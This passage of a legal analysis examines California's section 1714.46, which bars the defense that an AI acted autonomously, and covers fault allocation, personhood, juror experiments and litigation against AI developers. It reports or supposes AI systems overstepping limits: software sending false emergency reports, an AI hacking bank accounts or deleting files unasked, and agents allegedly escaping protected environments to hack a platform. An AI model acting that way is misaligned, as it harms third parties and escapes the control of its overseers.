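Yao's proposed standard of care for developers would fill the gap in Lior's argument about which precautions a company should take. Under this standard, an AI agent should ask for approval before it does anything risky or irreversible, show how uncertain its advice is, check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep secure records. The standard may work less well in practice because, as Yao acknowledges, users may get into the habit of approving every request.

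The method also depends on detailed logs of what the user asked and what the AI did. The company being sued will often control those logs. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence against the company. No one has yet tested the method against a body of decided cases.

*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article on the *Texas Law Review*'s website, proposes a compromise on superseding cause. An AI's intervention would probably not relieve its developer of all liability, but it could reduce the developer's share of the fault. But no one would pay any share assigned to the AI. In California, a developer who asked for such a reduction would also risk making the argument that section 1714.46 forbids.

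For cases where a victim can't tell whose AI caused the harm, Lior suggests market share liability, under which each company pays in proportion to its sales. California's Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Sindell* for DES, a drug that many manufacturers had sold in identical form. Courts have been reluctant to extend it, and AI seems a poor candidate because two chatbots may use similar methods and still differ greatly in how carefully their developers tested them.

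### Intent and legal personhood

Some claims, such as fraud, require proof that someone intended to do wrong, but an AI may commit what looks like fraud without anyone having intended it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape liability as a result. They propose that courts presume an AI intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care. They argue that a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

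Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation. A public figure who sues over a false statement must normally show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot that invents a list of crimes has no such state of mind, so they would treat it like a defectively designed product and ask whether its developer had tested it, filtered its output and warned users.

Ayres and Balkin defend the lower threshold by pointing out that the usual one protects human speakers who might otherwise be afraid to speak, and an AI has no such fear. But its developer may, and a company facing many defamation suits could make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians' misconduct at all, even when it really happened. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not excuse defamation by human speakers just because listeners want to hear them. That is true, but human speakers already have the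 protection that this proposal would deny to developers.

Their article appeared before the bill and seems to have influenced it. The Privacy Committee cited the article, and the committee's statement that AI systems "are not responsible actors" but tools used by human beings closely follows a passage in it. But AB 316 did not adopt their proposal on intent. A plaintiff alleging fraud must still prove intent, and the committee left open how she could do so when the false statement came from an AI.

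A more radical response would be to make the AI a legal person that a plaintiff could sue, though the plaintiff might win and collect nothing. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Michael Duffy's warning, in a 2023 article in the *Monash University Law Review*, that the people and companies who profit from AI might then "ultimately avoid liability for the consequences of their creation."

Whether Duffy's fear came true would depend on how a legislature designed the new status. Corporations are legal persons, but an employee who injures someone while working for one can still be personally liable. A legislature could similarly keep developers liable, or it could require every AI to carry insurance. Duffy said only that personhood "may" lead to the result he feared, and he limited his warning to "the present state of things."

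Several recent articles conclude that legal personhood for AI would add little. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts can get the practical benefits of personhood without granting it, by attributing an AI's conduct to people. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an abstract by Shruti Rajagopalan, who finds personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. She notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom the authorities could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that role, and legal personhood would not supply one.

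Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, are more open to personhood. They think treating some future systems purely as objects could make the law incoherent, for instance if people wanted to marry companion robots or leave them money. Their argument gives less support to letting people sue an AI over injuries, because they accept that today's liability cases may be manageable while the law treats AI as an object.

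AB 316 does not address whether an AI could be a legal person. Its comparative-fault provision, subsection (c)(2) in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, covers "any other person or entity." If California made AI a legal person, a developer could argue that this phrase included its own AI and ask the jury to assign the system part of the blame. That would conflict with subsection (b)'s bar on the autonomy defense, and a court would have to decide which provision prevailed.

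## What a defendant can still argue

Section 1714.46 preserves other defenses, which may rest on the same facts as the argument it bars. XYZ Corp., the navigation company in the Assembly's example, may not argue that its software caused a crash on its own, but it may still present evidence that nobody could have foreseen the crash or that someone else was at fault. The bar's practical effect depends largely on how well courts can distinguish these arguments.

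### Unforeseeable harm

In the original example, a vehicle running XYZ's undertested software hit a pedestrian at a road closure. Without AB 316, XYZ could have argued that the AI's decision was a superseding cause. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction on that defense, *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), requires a defendant to prove that a third party acted after the defendant did, that a reasonable person would consider the third party's conduct highly unusual, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that the harm differed in kind from what could have been expected from the defendant's own conduct.

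The instruction has a blank for the third party's name and refers to that party's "misconduct," so it does not fit software well. But its notes quote broader court decisions. One defines a superseding cause as the act of a third person "or other force," and in another the court accepted that an unforeseeable bankruptcy could be one. A judge might therefore have adapted the instruction to an AI, but subsection (b) now rules that out.

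XYZ would probably have lost this argument anyway. A collision is the kind of harm to expect from badly tested navigation software, so XYZ could not have proved the fourth point. According to another decision in the notes, only the "general character" of the harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens.

XYZ can still blame a later event unrelated to the AI's independence. If a hacker had altered the software, XYZ could use the companion instruction on crimes and intentional wrongs, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025). This defense would be one of the "other" affirmative defenses that (c)(1) protects. Superseding cause is an affirmative defense about causation, which may also explain why affirmative defenses and causation appear together in (c)(1).

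XYZ could also argue that the skipped tests made no difference. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* quotes a decision that a defendant can't escape responsibility just because another "person, condition, or event" was also a substantial factor. Under the same decision, though, conduct is not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened without it. If XYZ's engineers can show that the recommended tests would not have revealed the fault, XYZ may win despite its carelessness. Subdivision (c)(1) allows this evidence about causation, which concerns the tests rather than the AI's freedom to act.

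If XYZ had instead tested its software with reasonable care and the vehicle still accelerated, the pedestrian would lose her negligence claim before superseding cause came up, because a court normally considers that defense only after finding the defendant negligent. Subsection (b) would not help her, because XYZ could defend itself without mentioning autonomy, by presenting its test records and its evidence that nobody could have anticipated the failure.

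In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents more generally if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The pedestrian's best alternative is strict liability, but only if a court treats the software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida accepted that the Character.AI app could be a product (Rinkerman 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). That ruling was preliminary and does not bind California courts.

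XYZ's defense would also be weaker after the first crash, because the company would then know that its software can accelerate at a closure. If it left the software on the road unchanged, the next injured pedestrian would have a much better negligence claim. Jurors may be skeptical of the defense even in the first case. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

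The barred and permitted arguments are hardest to separate when a careless company's AI causes an unusual kind of harm. Suppose XYZ's undertested software learned to clear its route by sending false emergency reports, and a patient died because an ambulance had responded to one of them. XYZ could argue that no reasonable navigation company would have foreseen such a death. It would rely on almost the same evidence as it would for the barred autonomy defense.

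The plaintiff could cite the California Assembly's staff analysis, which mentions foreclosing claims that an AI "acted unforeseeably." But excluding XYZ's evidence would leave the word "foreseeability" in (c)(1) with little effect, and the enacted text should count for more than a staff analysis. The judge could instead admit the evidence and tell the jury that the AI's independence is not an excuse in itself. XYZ would then have to persuade the jury that a reasonable company could not have foreseen the harm, not merely that the AI caused it autonomously.

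XYZ may not lose much by giving up the autonomy defense in such a case. It would have had to prove a superseding cause, whereas the plaintiff has to prove negligence, including that the risk was foreseeable. The law firm Jones Walker calls the statute narrow because defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. That seems right, although subdivision (b) prevents a defendant from winning on autonomy alone.

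### A share of fault for the AI

A defendant might still try to assign part of the fault to the AI itself. Subsection (c)(2) of section 1714.46 allows evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity," and the section does not define "entity." The defendant could argue that the word covers its software and that subsection (b) bars autonomy only as a complete defense.

A court would probably reject the argument that the AI is an "entity" that should bear 40 percent of the fault. The law imposes no duty of care on software, so software can't be negligent. "Entity" more naturally means an organization, such as the company that built the vehicle. Assigning the AI a 40 percent share also amounts to asserting that it autonomously caused 40 percent of the harm, and subdivision (b) has no exception for partial blame. The corresponding instruction for strict liability, the Judicial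 Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*, likewise concerns the fault of a "third person."

The question matters because Civil Code section 1431.2 makes each defendant in a personal injury, property damage or wrongful death case liable for non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering, only in proportion to its own fault. Suppose the pedestrian has $1,000,000 in non-economic damages and the jury is inclined to put 60 percent of the fault on XYZ and 40 percent on the AI. How much XYZ owes depends on how the AI's share is treated.

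| Who receives the AI's 40 percent | XYZ owes | Vehicle manufacturer owes | Pedestrian can collect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The AI keeps it | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| XYZ | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The vehicle manufacturer | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000, if both can pay |
| The pedestrian | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |

If a share of the fault could stay with the AI, XYZ would save $400,000 and nobody would owe the pedestrian that amount. That would bring back much of the autonomy defense. It would not affect her economic damages, such as medical bills and lost wages, because a defendant at fault can still be liable for all of those, minus any share for her own fault.

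Only the pedestrian's own fault reduces the total she is entitled to. The California Assembly's analysis incorrectly says that her recovery would fall "in proportion to any fault assigned to other parties." If the jury assigned 30 percent of the fault to the vehicle's manufacturer and 70 percent to XYZ, section 1431.2 would limit XYZ's share of the non-economic damages to $700,000, but she could collect the other $300,000 from the manufacturer. XYZ could still owe all of her economic damages. The error matters here because an AI, unlike the manufacturer, can't pay its share.

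Jurors may blame the AI even if no verdict form lists it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame in a preregistered experiment with 199 online participants in the United States. Each participant judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a scam with a cloned voice or the deletion of a company's files. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

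Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their scenarios, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one scenario. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the files without asking and would not separately blame the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion." No lawyer had suggested this reasoning, which is close to the autonomy defense.

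Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the individual judgments. In 71 of these, or 73 percent, when participants could no longer blame the AI, they shifted some of its share to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the deployer. That figure is too high because it includes participants who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the victim or user still received extra blame in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 percent.

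The shift can be expensive for a victim. One participant first put 10 percent of the fault on the victim, 40 on the deployer, 35 on the user and 15 on the AI. With the AI removed, the participant put 25 percent on the victim, 30 on the deployer and 45 on the user. If non-economic damages were $1,000,000, the deployer would owe $300,000, compared with $550,000 if it had absorbed the AI's share. The increase in the victim's own share would cost her $150,000, and she would have to collect more of the rest from a user who might not have the money.

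Nguyen and colleagues would make careless deployers and users jointly liable, so a victim could collect all the damages she is owed from whichever can pay. They acknowledge that this would not help when the AI's blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. They also checked whether jurors who knew the financial consequences of such rules would adjust their findings to help the victim. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group.

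The experiment is only a rough guide to a California trial. Participants read short descriptions and decided without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors to challenge them. Unlike real jurors, they first gave the AI a percentage and then learned that this wasn't allowed, which may have influenced their second answer. Nobody told them about section 1714.46. A judge might be able to reduce the shift by explaining that a company remains responsible for its own carelessness even if its AI acted independently.

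*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how an AI's autonomy affects people's views of what caused a harm. The participants were British and American, with 50 in the first experiment and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100, and in the first experiment the AI averaged 80 and the user 42.

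The second experiment varied who made the decisions. When the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62. When the AI chose the method, the ratings reversed, with 80 for the AI and 51 for the user. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. A deployer might therefore benefit considerably from telling a jury that the AI picked its own method. This is some evidence that the autonomy defense could have worked on jurors even if judges thought it weak.

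It would probably have worked less well for a developer like XYZ. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security evaluations that could have revealed the problem. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI, even though the AI had done the hacking. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but had little effect on the AI's. In the fifth experiment, describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, cut the user's causal rating from 51 to 25 when the AI chose the method. A deployer's lawyer could shift blame just by explaining how the system works, and (c) may well allow that explanation.

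Participants could give every party a high score, so these ratings are not shares of fault. Participants also did not award damages or apply legal tests. All five experiments involved the same deliberate crime, so they may be weak evidence about accidents such as a misread scan. Neither study can show how often real jurors blame an AI, or whether deliberation and a judge's instructions would change their minds.

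### The court record since January 2026

The California Assembly's final analysis called the bill "largely preemptive," because companies sued over AI had relied on the First Amendment, Section 230, or the plaintiff's failure to prove part of the claim, rather than on the AI's autonomy. The law firm Baker Botts writes that "some AI developers have attempted to assert" the autonomy defense. The clearest examples seem to be foreign, since another firm, DLA Piper (2026), refers to a similar "third-party defense" in German and Canadian cases.

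No court appears to have interpreted section 1714.46 in its first eleven months, and even pleadings that cite it are hard to find. The best-known California case over harm from a chatbot began before the law took effect. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in the spring of 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

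OpenAI's response in November 2025 did not rely on the argument that ChatGPT acted autonomously. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT," that Raine had been at risk for years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also accused Raine of deliberately working around its safety filters. The family accuses the company of releasing the model despite concerns about how much it flattered users.

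In the filing, OpenAI also blamed Raine's "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to a passage quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News report. "Unforeseeable" describes the boy's conduct rather than the chatbot's. These arguments all concern causation, foreseeability or another person's fault, so subsection (c) would allow OpenAI to make them even if the law applied to the case.

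It is unclear whether section 1714.46 applies to harm that occurred before it took effect. The section doesn't address earlier harm, and California's Civil Code is not retroactive unless it expressly says so. That favors OpenAI if the bar changes the legal consequences of what the company did in 2025. But courts often apply new rules about the conduct of a trial to any trial held after the rules take effect. The Raines could argue that "may not assert" is such a rule, although "shall not be a defense" looks more like a change in liability. The question would matter only if OpenAI blamed the harm on the chatbot's autonomy.

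The case may still produce useful rulings on causation and fault. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) addressed a petition to coordinate it with other suits over ChatGPT. By August, a San Francisco judge had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side of the coordinated litigation, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The litigation was still ongoing on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

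OpenAI took a similar approach in Florida, where a woman sued it over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no obligation to alert anyone. The autonomy defense would add little in cases like these, because another person made the final decision and is the more obvious one to blame.

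Suits over AI agents are a better test. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacked an outside platform. Here the plaintiffs, not the defendants, stress that the AI acted "without human control." They use its autonomy as evidence against the companies, which they say knew they had no reliable way to control their systems.

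Subsection (b) restricts only defendants, so it does not stop plaintiffs from doing this. But the groups want a court order rather than damages, and the bar applies when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff." The companies could dispute whether the groups themselves were harmed this way. Lansing (2026) notes in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* that the State of California also sued OpenAI that month. The same question could arise in that case.

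Amazon obtained an injunction that kept the AI company Perplexity's bots off its website. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction while noting the limits of its holding, according to Mealey's Artificial Intelligence (2026). The dispute raised the related question of whose act it is when an AI agent visits a site for a customer. Either answer, the customer's or Perplexity's, would attribute the visit to a person or a company rather than to the agent. The case offers little guidance on section 1714.46 because it concerned access to a website, not liability for an injury.

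Congress could also override the law. In March 2026, as Rinkerman notes, the White House recommended that Congress preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws and set a national framework. If Congress passed such a law, its wording would determine whether section 1714.46 survived, and California could argue that the section is ordinary tort law rather than AI regulation. Even if the section were preempted, a defendant would have to persuade a judge that software can be a superseding cause.

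### Contracts between developers and deployers

The law gives deployers a reason to reconsider their contracts with AI vendors. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumor, the patient has $1,000,000 in economic damages, and a jury puts 20 percent of the fault on the hospital and 80 percent on the developer. The patient may collect the full amount from the hospital, which would then have to seek $800,000 from the developer. If their contract limits the developer's liability to $100,000, the hospital could end up paying $900,000.

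The hospital should therefore try to raise that limit and get indemnity, a promise that the developer will reimburse it for harm the software causes. It should also require the developer to carry insurance, in case the developer can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies can negotiate over such risks before an accident or in a settlement afterward. The contract can't reduce what the patient may claim, because she never agreed to it.

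Subsection (c)(2) lets the hospital blame the developer, but the developer may be the only one with the test results and system logs needed to prove its fault. The contract should give the hospital access to them and require the developer to report known flaws promptly. The hospital also needs records of the precautions it took, and Monroy advises companies that deploy autonomous systems to document their risk controls. The developer will want the hospital to promise in return that doctors will review every scan and that updates will be installed on time.
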